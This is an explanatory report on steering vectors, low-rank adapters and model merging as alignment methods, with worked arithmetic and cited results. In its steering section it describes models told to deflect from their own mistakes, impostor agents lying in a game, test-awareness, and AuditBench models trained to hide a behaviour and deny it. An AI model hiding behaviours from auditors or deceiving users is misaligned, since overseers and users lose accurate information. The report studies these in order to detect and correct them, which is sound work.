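# Steering vectors, adapters and model merging: where they fall between training and decoding

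## What training-time and inference-time alignment usually mean

Alignment of large language models is the effort to make them behave as people intend, for example by following instructions and refusing to help with a crime. Researchers usually sort alignment methods into two groups. Training-time methods change the model before anyone uses it, while inference-time methods leave the model unchanged and intervene as it produces an answer ("inference" means running a finished model). This division works well for the best-known methods in each group, but less well for steering vectors, low-rank adapters and model merging.

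### From prompt to next token

Given the prompt "How do I get into a locked car?", a language model first looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) follows Meta's LLaMA design and has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

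Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector at "car" can come to reflect "locked". A feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the update in this form:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

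*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. So if someone with access to the running model adds a vector, later layers will process that too.

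The weights are the stored numbers inside the layers that determine what the attention and feed-forward steps compute. They stay the same from prompt to prompt until someone changes them. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular prompt, and the residual stream is the part of them that matters most below. Some authors prefer the word "representations" for activations, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the two terms interchangeably.

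After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix of weights to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the leading candidates for the first word of the reply are "Smash" with a logit of 3.0 and "Call" with 2.5, and every other token scores far lower. Their probabilities are then about 62% and 38%.

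Decoding picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, here "Smash". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and would start the reply with "Call" nearly four times in ten. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again for the next one. The term "decoding" commonly covers any procedure that turns the model's successive logits into text, including any reweighting or search along the way. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) also offers a stricter definition, in which decoding means maximising some score.

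### Changing the weights

One way to make the reply begin with "Call" is to change the model's weights. The standard method is gradient training, which uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. For every weight, the training software works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

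*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) describes three rounds of training that language models typically go through. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller, curated set of good responses. In preference optimisation, it learns from comparisons in which people or another AI system mark the better of two answers to the same prompt.

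The classic version of the last round is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They assume that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal rewards mean a coin flip, and a gap of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. Training pushes the reward model towards whatever numbers make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights of the language model itself to maximise

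average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The second term penalises the model for diverging far from its initial version, because a model trained only to maximise reward tends to produce odd text that exploits errors in the reward model.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

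probability of an answer ∝ starting model's probability × e^(reward/β)

Solving this for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so developers can fit the language model directly to the annotators' choices.

RLHF and DPO both produce a new set of weights. If training goes well, these weights give "Call" a higher logit than "Smash" whenever somebody asks about a locked car, so ordinary decoding favors "Call".

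### Changing the choice of token

Guided decoding brings in the reward later, when the model is already writing. A simple example is ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) introduced in *ARGS*. At each step the procedure takes the *k* tokens that the language model ranks highest, tries each one on the end of the text so far, and runs a reward model on the result. It then computes

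score = language model's output for the token + *w* × reward

and, in the greedy version, keeps the token with the highest score before moving to the next position. Setting *w* to zero gives back ordinary decoding. In the invented example, suppose that *w* is 1.5 and that the reward is 0.2 for a reply starting with "Smash" and 1.0 for one starting with "Call". The scores become 3.3 and 4.0, and the reply starts with "Call", though no weight in the language model has moved.

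Khanov and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, but this figure is somewhat circular because the same reward model guided the decoding and measured the result. They also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it rated the guided answers as better or equal 64.33% of the time. This test is more independent, though it counts ties as successes. Guidance also adds computation, because the reward model has to evaluate *k* candidates for every token. When guidance was increased past a certain *w*, even the average reward started to fall.

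A coarser alternative, best-of-N, samples N complete answers and returns the one with the highest reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) bounds the number of samples this kind of selection needs. If the model produces a good answer with probability γ, (1/γ) × log(1/ε) samples are enough to include at least one good answer with probability 1 − ε. If one answer in ten is good, 47 samples are enough for a 99% chance. The reward model must still score a good answer highest, and if the model almost never produces one, the required N becomes impractically large.

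Preference training and guided decoding aim for much the same behaviour. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) writes the token-level rule as the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(*w* × reward). This has the same form as the optimal solution to the RLHF objective, with *w* in place of 1/β. The match is only approximate, because RLHF reweights whole answers while a guided decoder reweights one token at a time, and an exact conversion would require summing over every possible continuation. Still, it suggests that the two approaches differ mostly in where and when the reweighting happens, and much less in the behaviour developers want.

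### The division, and four questions inside it

Recent papers treat the division as common ground. Hanneke and colleagues write that the usual methodology "falls into two categories": reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and inference-time alignment, which does not update the model's parameters (weights). Berdoz and colleagues also divide methods into "two broad categories", those that modify the parameters during training and those that "steer generation on the fly". *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes training-time alignment as replacing the model's parameters with an updated set and running inference with those.

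Papers define training-time alignment fairly consistently, but they differ more on which methods count as inference-time alignment. Hanneke and colleagues define inference-time methods as those that select or steer responses according to a reward signal. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, include anything that steers behaviour during generation without changing the weights. Their definition covers prompt engineering and steering vectors, neither of which needs a reward model.

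Underneath the wording, the division answers four questions at once:

- What does the method change?
- How did someone compute the change?
- When does the change apply?
- How long does it last?

Preference training changes the model's weights by gradient training before the model is used, and the change lasts until someone changes the weights again. Guided decoding changes the scores that decide the next token by adding two numbers during generation, and the change lasts for that one response. The two methods differ in what they change, how, when and for how long. With methods like these, anyone who knows one of the four answers can guess the rest, so a two-way label is enough.

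The time at which a change is applied is a poor guide to whether gradients were used to make it. Guided decoding adds two numbers, but one comes from a reward model, which Khanov and colleagues trained with gradients on preference pairs, much as they would have for RLHF. The method avoids gradient updates to the model that writes the text, but the system as a whole still depends on them. Other inference-time methods depend on training even more. The decoding method of Berdoz and colleagues compares the probabilities from a model before and after DPO and favours tokens that DPO made more likely, so it requires preference training first. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) includes an "inference-time" method that first requires training an extra layer.

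When these two questions have different answers, the other two can as well, and the three methods in this report are examples. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small trained addition to a weight matrix, which an operator can attach to the base model or remove from it. Model merging combines the weights of several models into one, by averaging or similar arithmetic.

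| Method | What changes | How someone computed it | When it applies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Weights | Gradient training on comparisons | Before use | Until someone changes the weights again |
| Guided decoding | Scores for the next token | Arithmetic on the spot, with a trained reward model | During generation | One response |
| Steering vector | Activations | Often by averaging and subtracting recorded activations, in advance | During generation | As long as the operator keeps adding it |
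| Low-rank adapter | Weights, through a removable addition | Gradient training | From the moment of attachment, which can be per request | As long as it stays attached |
| Model merging | Weights | Arithmetic on the weights of trained models | Before use | Until someone changes the weights again |

Each of the last three rows combines properties of the first two or adds a new one. Merging differs from preference training only in how it changes the model. An adapter is trained with gradients but applied at close to the time of decoding. A steering vector acts during generation, but it changes activations, which neither preference training nor guided decoding edits directly. One fixed vector can serve any number of requests.

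There are good reasons to doubt that these methods fall outside both groups. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that adapters and related methods still depend on gradient training, even though they are more efficient. An adapter may therefore be an unusual way of delivering ordinary training. Merging uses no gradients itself, but it needs models that have already been trained, and it produces a new set of weights, which is all that the definition in *Safety Context Injection* requires of the result. Steering vectors leave the weights unchanged and act while the model runs. The broad definition makes them inference-time methods, and *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) groups them with decoding methods. To argue that steering vectors fit neither group, one would have to show either that inference-time alignment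 must involve a reward, or that changing a model's internal computation differs in some important way from changing how it picks words.

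## Steering vectors: changing activations while the model runs

A steering vector is a vector that an operator adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer, with the same number of dimensions as the stream at one token position. The usual way to find one is by contrast, running the model on texts that show a behaviour and on matching texts that show the opposite, then subtracting one set of activations from the other.

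### Building the vector and adding it

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which other papers often cite under the name Rimsky, sets out a widely used version of the recipe. It starts with multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Adding "(A)" to the question produces a text that shows corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by humans, while changing only that letter to "B" produces a text that shows the opposite.

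The researchers run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. They do this for hundreds of questions and take the average difference:

v = (1/N) × sum over all pairs of [activation with wanted answer − activation with opposite answer]

N is the number of pairs. Subtraction removes what the two texts have in common, such as the topic, and averaging reduces the effect of anything specific to one question. Each difference also includes the effect of the answer letter, because activations at "A" always differ from activations at "B". If the desired answer were always A, the vector would partly represent the letter.

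During generation, the operator replaces the activation *h* at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

at every position after the user's prompt. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

Researchers choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models on 50 fresh questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the model with 7 billion weights, while layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the model with 13 billion. These layers come slightly after the point, about a third of the way through the model, where activations for the two kinds of answer begin to form separate clusters. For refusal in the smaller model, the clusters appear quite suddenly at layer 10. Strength is limited in practice because larger multipliers made free-form answers worse, as judged by both GPT-4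 and human readers.

In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The paper describes the effect as consistent across all seven behaviours it covers, but in one of its tables, adding the sycophancy vector to the larger model slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, barely changed.

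### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that a model's activations have only two numbers, and that a developer wants more cautious answers. Three invented pairs give these readings:

| Pair | Cautious answer | Reckless answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (1, 4) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (1, −1) |

The average difference is v = (2, 0). The second number varies a lot from question to question, but this variation is unrelated to caution, so it averages out to zero.

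Suppose somebody asks how to get into a locked car, and the activation at the chosen layer is (0.5, 3). With α = 1 it becomes (2.5, 3). Suppose also that each extra unit of the first number raises the logit of "Call" by 0.5 relative to "Smash". Without steering, the logit of "Smash" is 0.5 higher, which gives it a probability of about 62%. With α = 1, "Call" has 62% instead. With α = 2, "Call" rises to 82%, and with α = −1, "Smash" has 82%. The later layers of a real model respond less predictably, so doubling α may not double the shift, and adding too large a vector produces garbled text.

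In terms of the four questions, a plain contrastive vector changes activations during generation for as long as the operator keeps adding it. Developers compute it in advance using forward passes (ordinary runs of the model), subtraction and averaging, without a loss or an optimiser. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

Steering can fairly be called "training-free" because it uses no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged, but the label is misleading if taken to mean that no data is needed. The method needs contrasting examples, then more examples to choose the layer and strength by trying different settings and keeping the ones that score best.

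### How the method developed in 2023

Researchers were already editing activations before they had this method. The Plug and Play Language Model, from 2020, used a separate classifier to push activations towards a target attribute, with repeated forward and backward passes. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to search for each steering vector separately. Several papers between June and December 2023 showed how to produce the vectors with much less computation.

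Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted truthful answers from LLaMA models. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. For each head they trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell from the head's activations whether an answer is true. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best one reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the heads with the highest accuracy and replaced each one's output with

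output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction associated with truth in that head, and σ is the standard deviation of activations along it, so α is measured in standard deviations. For θ they considered both the probe's own direction and the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, truthfulness on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The probes were trained on questions from the same benchmark, and gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. Stronger steering made answers less helpful.

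Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and "Hate", for example, subtracts the second set of activations from the first, scales the result and adds it at some positions of a new prompt. A vector about weddings made GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, mention weddings in over 90% of its outputs at the best layer, against about 2% without it. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering only lowered the toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

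Turner and colleagues also sorted earlier methods by two of the four questions, evidently because one label was not enough. They asked whether a vector changes weights or activations and how researchers obtained it.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) made steering part of a larger programme for studying models from the top down, with patterns of activation as the basic unit instead of single neurons or circuits. The programme has two parts, reading and control, and a later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps that definition. To read a concept, Zou and colleagues put each of many texts into a question about how much of the concept it contains, record the model's activations and fit a linear model to them. The texts need no labels. A developer can use the result to monitor a model without steering it. The programme also includes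 methods that tune the model's representations, so not all representation engineering works on a frozen model.

Contrastive activation addition came last, in December 2023. Panickssery and colleagues replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with a large dataset of pairs to reduce noise, and moved from small pretrained models to chat models already trained with RLHF. They also steered behaviours closer to the concerns of alignment researchers, such as sycophancy and self-preservation.

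### Why adding a direction might work

The theoretical backing for all this is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a concept, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as a direction in its activations. An activation would then be roughly a sum:

h = (strength of concept 1 × direction 1) + (strength of concept 2 × direction 2) + …

If that is right, adding a multiple of direction 1 strengthens concept 1 without changing the others. Projecting the activation onto a concept's direction also measures that concept's strength, provided that the directions are close to perpendicular. Park, Choe and Veitch formalized the hypothesis in 2024. According to Ostermann and colleagues, the 2024 paper defines linear representation once for a model's outputs, which connects to probing, and once for its inputs, which connects to steering. It then shows that a suitable way of measuring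 angles unites the two definitions.

The hypothesis probably doesn't hold for every concept in every model. Li and colleagues trained a second truth probe at right angles to the first, and it still did better than chance, so that head represents truth along more than one direction. Joad and colleagues reported in 2026 that different kinds of refusal involve different directions.

Steering can work under a weaker assumption. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on the claim that approximate linear structure is stable and common enough to support reliable intervention in practice. A direction that only roughly represents a concept can still shift behaviour as intended, but experiments have given mixed results on how reliably it does so.

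### When steering fails

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites three papers from 2024 in which steering effects varied widely between behaviours and were sometimes counterproductive. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), looks for the cause in the activations used to build a contrastive vector. Its main measure is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

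The three pairs in the example above have cosines of 1, 0.95 and 0.71, an average of 0.89. Suppose the differences had instead been (2, 6), (3, −5) and (1, −1). They also average to (2, 0), so the developer would get exactly the same vector, but the average cosine would fall to 0.51. The differences for individual questions now point in quite different directions, so there is less reason to expect the vector to suit the next prompt.

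In the 2026 study, higher agreement predicted more successful steering. The sizes of the differences were much less of a problem because they clustered around a typical value in every dataset. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between positive and negative activations had almost no relation to how strongly the behaviour showed up after steering. A developer therefore can't pick a good vector by its size alone.

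Model size may matter too, but the evidence is thin. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and found weaker effects in larger ones. They fit the curve

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42 × billions of weights)

This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the drop is between the two smallest. A curve with three adjustable constants can also pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off. The paper covers one behaviour in one family of old models, and later work produced large effects in a model with 70 billion weights.

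### Steering only where it seems necessary

The plain formula adds the same vector to every token, including tokens that already show the desired behaviour. Many later methods make the change depend on the activation. Skifstad and colleagues borrow from control engineering. Their method measures how strongly a feature is present at each layer and corrects any difference from a target. It scales the correction using a linear approximation of how a change at one layer affects later layers.

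Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a simpler rule with a cut-off. They train a logistic regression classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, which gives them a direction and a boundary. For every token, the software projects the activation onto that direction and intervenes only if the result falls on the dishonest side of the boundary.

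They test two versions of this rule. Steer-to-target moves every token below the boundary to one fixed reading, well inside the honest range. Steer-to-mirror reflects the token across the boundary, so a token just below it barely moves. In the two-dimensional example, the reading is simply the first number. Suppose that the boundary is at 1.5 and the target at 4, and that both fixed steering and mirroring use a strength of 1:

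| Reading before steering | Fixed steering | Steer-to-target | Steer-to-mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Herbster and colleagues ran the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the honesty scenarios, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) assigns the model a role and describes a mistake it made, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. An aligned version of the prompt ends with an instruction to report truthfully, and a malicious version ends with an instruction to deflect. The researchers built the vector from 50 scenarios and tested it on 112 others. A second set of prompts contrasted compassion with dismissiveness. Another language model scored all answers from 0 to 100.

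The results for Llama, with changes in MMLU score in percentage points, were:

| Condition | Honesty | MMLU change | Compassion | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned prompt, no steering | 93 | – | 81 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Malicious prompt, fixed steering | 75 | −13 | 78 | −7 |
| Malicious prompt, steer-to-target | 77 | −16 | 75 | −4 |
| Malicious prompt, steer-to-mirror | 62 | −3 | 71 | 0 |

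All three methods recover much of the wanted behaviour. The scores may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose each layer and strength from the same sweep that produced them. Steer-to-mirror, which steers selectively, reduces capability the least but also restores the least honesty.

The 16-point loss for steer-to-target comes from a misplaced boundary. On Llama, neutral text such as exam questions often falls on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method moves harmless tokens to a distant target. On Qwen, where this does not happen, the loss is about 0.6 points, but the honesty score under steer-to-target was 66, compared with 80 for fixed steering. The advantage of the selective methods was clearer in a third experiment, on toxicity in Llama. They kept the quality of ordinary answers close to that of the unsteered model, whereas fixed steering at the strength needed to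 restore polite answers lost 94% of comparisons with the unsteered model.

The effect of steering depends heavily on which tokens are steered. The figures above come from steering every token, including the prompt. When the researchers steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty fell from 75 to 38 under fixed steering and from 77 to 42 under steer-to-target. Apparently much of the benefit comes from weakening the malicious instructions as the model processes the prompt.

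The same honesty vector also helped in settings it wasn't designed for. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with steer-to-target and 75.5% with steer-to-mirror. In a version of the game *Among Us*, where impostors win by lying to their crewmates, steering the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with steer-to-target and 80% with steer-to-mirror. Herbster and colleagues attribute this increase to honesty because they find that neither method measurably harms capability. That seems inconsistent with the 16 points that steer-to-target lost on the same model. Some impostors may simply have played worse, so the 80% figure is safer evidence of honesty.

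These methods only partly address the failures described earlier. A cut-off or feedback rule controls the strength of steering and which tokens it applies to, but if the underlying examples give conflicting directions, the steering will still follow a poor one. Better examples address this more directly, and Herbster and colleagues credit much of their success to the quality of their contrasting data and a careful choice of layer.

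Their vector also differs from the plain contrastive one because it comes from logistic regression, which uses a loss and an optimiser to train a classifier but leaves the language model unchanged. For Llama, the resulting direction is nearly the same as the simple average difference, with a cosine of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion. Other methods optimise the vector itself, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* for vectors added just before the output matrix. Two steering vectors can therefore serve the same purpose in a running model even if only one was trained.

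### Steering as a test instrument

Developers can also steer a model just to learn about it, with no plan to deploy the steered version. Pushing activations along a direction associated with honest answers should change the model's behaviour if the behaviour depends on those activations, but should change little if they merely accompany honest answers. Before releasing a model that behaves well in safety tests, a developer could use a probe to find a direction associated with recognising a test, subtract it, and rerun the tests to see whether the model still behaves well. Herbster and colleagues list this kind of evaluation awareness as a target for future work.

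They did test steering as an audit tool, on a benchmark called AuditBench, which uses models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI agent tries to identify the behaviour, and one of its tools lets it question the model with a steering vector switched on. The agent succeeded in 42–44% of cases without steering and 35–39% with the benchmark's original honesty vector. With the new vector and the two selective methods, it succeeded in 83–91%.

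Herbster and colleagues suggest using honesty steering in the same way in audits before deployment. This would be neither training nor deployment, because the auditor would not change the weights and no user would receive a steered answer. The auditor would apply the vector only during the test, and the results may lead the developer to retrain the model or delay its release.

AuditBench is easier than a real audit in that its creators planted the hidden behaviours and so can recognise a false confession. Strong steering can also push activations outside their normal range, and the resulting output may reveal little about how the unsteered model behaves. An auditor who does not know the hidden behaviour would need to confirm a steered confession by other means, such as trying to trigger the behaviour in the unsteered model.

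## Low-rank adapters: trained once, switched on per request

Unlike a steering vector, a low-rank adapter changes a model's weights, but an operator can store the change in a separate file and undo it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *LoRA* because full fine-tuning had become awkward for very large models. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so a company that fine-tuned it for a hundred tasks would have to store a hundred files of 350 gigabytes each.

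### The arithmetic of a small update

Take one weight matrix W, which multiplies an input vector *x* to give W*x*. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a matrix of the same size that holds all the changes made in training. LoRA requires ΔW to be the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer chooses *r*, called the rank, and keeps it small. The constant α sets the strength of the update. Dividing α by *r* reduces the need to retune other settings when the developer tries a different rank.

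For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the counts are:

- Full update: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- Low-rank update: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers

The adapter therefore has about 0.78% as many numbers as the matrix it modifies, but it is also more limited. A reduces the input from 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so for any input the update can only change the output by a combination of 16 directions, the columns of B.

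Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task requires changing its weights in only a few directions, and their experiments mostly supported this. On GLUE, a set of tests of English comprehension, they trained 4.7 million parameters for DeBERTa XXL and got an average score of 91.3. Earlier work had scored 91.1 by fine-tuning all 1.5 billion weights. For GPT-3, they found that an update of rank one or two could be enough, although the full matrices had a rank of up to 12,288.

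Developers train an adapter with gradients. They start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training then adjusts A and B to lower the loss and leaves W frozen. The loss can be any of the usual ones, since LoRA restricts only the form of the update. For example, a developer could use DPO to train an adapter for refusing dangerous requests, which would be preference training with fewer adjustable numbers.

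*Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that applies the same formula to personal writing style, training and storing one adapter per user. Each adapter trains on pairs of texts and learns to turn an AI-edited version into the user's own. The loss is computed only on the user's words, because otherwise the adapter would also learn to imitate the machine style it should remove.

### Two ways to run the same adapter

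Once an operator has A and B, one option is to compute W + (α/r)BA and store the result in place of W. Engineers call this merging the adapter. The other option is to leave W as it is and compute the adapter's contribution alongside it. The two give the same result because matrix multiplication distributes over addition:

(W + (α/r)BA)*x* = W*x* + (α/r)B(A*x*)

As an invented example, let W be the 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), B the column (1, 2), A the row (3, 1), and α/r = 2. The input *x* is (1, 2).

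- **Merged:** BA has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Doubling it and adding W gives rows (8, 3) and (12, 5). Multiplying by *x* gives (14, 22).
- **Separate:** W*x* is (4, 2). A*x* is 5, which B turns into (5, 10), and doubling gives (10, 20). The sum is again (14, 22).

On real hardware the last digits may differ, because computers round at each step and the two routes take different steps.

Merging adds no computation at run time, which Hu and colleagues presented as one of LoRA's main advantages over earlier adapters. They also pointed out that an operator can switch tasks by subtracting BA and adding another adapter's product. But a merged model can only do one task at a time, so if two users want different adapters at once, one has to wait or the operator needs a second copy.

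### Many adapters on one server

Servers usually process requests in batches. Much of the time needed to generate a token goes into moving weights from memory to the processor, and one transfer can serve the whole batch only if every request uses the same weights. A hundred models made by merging different adapters into the same base model could not share these transfers, even though the base model's weights might make up more than 99% of the numbers behind each one.

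*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) solves this by keeping the adapters separate. The system computes W*x* for all requests in the batch at once, then uses special code to compute each request's own low-rank term and add it on. It keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the graphics processor only those that the current batch needs. While one batch runs, it uses the queue to predict which adapters will be needed next and starts loading them.

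They tested the system on simulated traffic to a Llama model with 7 billion weights, running on one A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. For adapters of rank 8, the number of requests completed per second was:

| Number of adapters | S-LoRA | Separate merged models | Hugging Face PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
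| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA ran only about 5% slower with 2,000 adapters than with 5. The slowdown levels off because a batch can hold only so many requests, which limits how many adapters are in use at once, no matter how many are stored.

The comparison somewhat overstates S-LoRA's advantage. PEFT is mainly a library for training, and it ran without modern batching. The merged models ran on vLLM, a popular serving program that did not support LoRA at the time. Sheng and colleagues ran a fairer test of the basic idea by adding merging as an option in their own system. Merging was faster with a single adapter but slower with more than two, because the processor was partly idle during each switch.

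The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes two other systems that address the same problem. Punica contributed code for batching different adapters on one processor, and CaraServe starts work on the central processor while an adapter is still loading. By late 2025, batches that mix adapters had become routine, and Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* that existing serving frameworks handle them easily. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists more recent systems that compress the base model or run adapters on small devices.

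A public example is LoRA Land, a web application from the company Predibase. According to *LoRA Land* (2024), it served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from a single A100. Its server software fetches an adapter from storage when a request for it arrives, without delaying other requests, and moves idle adapters to cheaper memory. Two people using it at the same time could get answers from different fine-tuned models, even though the machine held only one full set of weights.

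### Switching on an adapter partway through a text

A server can easily change adapters between requests, but changing them in the middle of a conversation takes a lot of computation. In each attention step, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which it uses to process later tokens. The server stores these vectors in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. An ordinary adapter changes the matrices that produce keys and values, so if an operator attaches one after 10,000 tokens of conversation, the stored vectors are wrong for the adapted model and the server has to process all 10,000 tokens again.

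Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a chosen token onwards. For the matrix that produces keys, the rule is:

- Tokens before the switch: key = *x*W
- Tokens from the switch onwards: key = *x*(W + Δ)

Here Δ is the low-rank update, and *x* is now on the left because the paper writes vectors as rows. Queries and values follow the same rule. In these models, a token's internal states depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the switch cannot affect anything before it. Greenewald and colleagues prove that all internal states before the switch are identical to the base model's, so the adapter can use the existing cache unchanged.

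A short sequence of tokens appended to the text usually switches the adapter on. One adapter estimates how likely the base model's last answer is to be right. Its trigger is a marker that opens a turn for a speaker called "certainty", after which the adapter outputs a digit from 0 to 9. Other adapters check whether the retrieved documents can answer a question, or whether a prompt is a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training). The surrounding software would usually insert the trigger. Greenewald and colleagues note that the base model could in principle write the trigger itself, and so switch on an adapter, but they did not test this.

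This saves more time with longer prompts. In tests on seven models with up to 14 billion weights, the adapter's part of the job ran two to seven times faster with prompts of 250 tokens, and more than 20 times faster for most models with the longest prompts. Li and colleagues built the method into vLLM and measured speedups of up to 58 times for an adapter call that produces 16 tokens. Their code computes both the plain and the adapted output at each adapted matrix, then uses a mask to select one for each token. But to continue from text that the adapter wrote, the base model has to process that text again with its own weights.

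The effect on accuracy is less clear. Greenewald and colleagues compared ordinary and activated adapters on seven tasks and four models. Ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual results varied widely. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary adapter scored 86% on a Hindi sentence task and the activated one 35%, while on a question-writing task the scores were 52% and 89%. With so much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss in accuracy from activated adapters. On jailbreak detection, the activated adapter caught 86.3% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.3%, and the ordinary one caught 89.8% with a rate of 1.1%.

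Some loss is plausible because an activated adapter has to use whatever the base model stored from the conversation. An ordinary adapter can change how the model processes the conversation, and so can prepare information that the model will need later. Greenewald and colleagues found that activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank to compensate.

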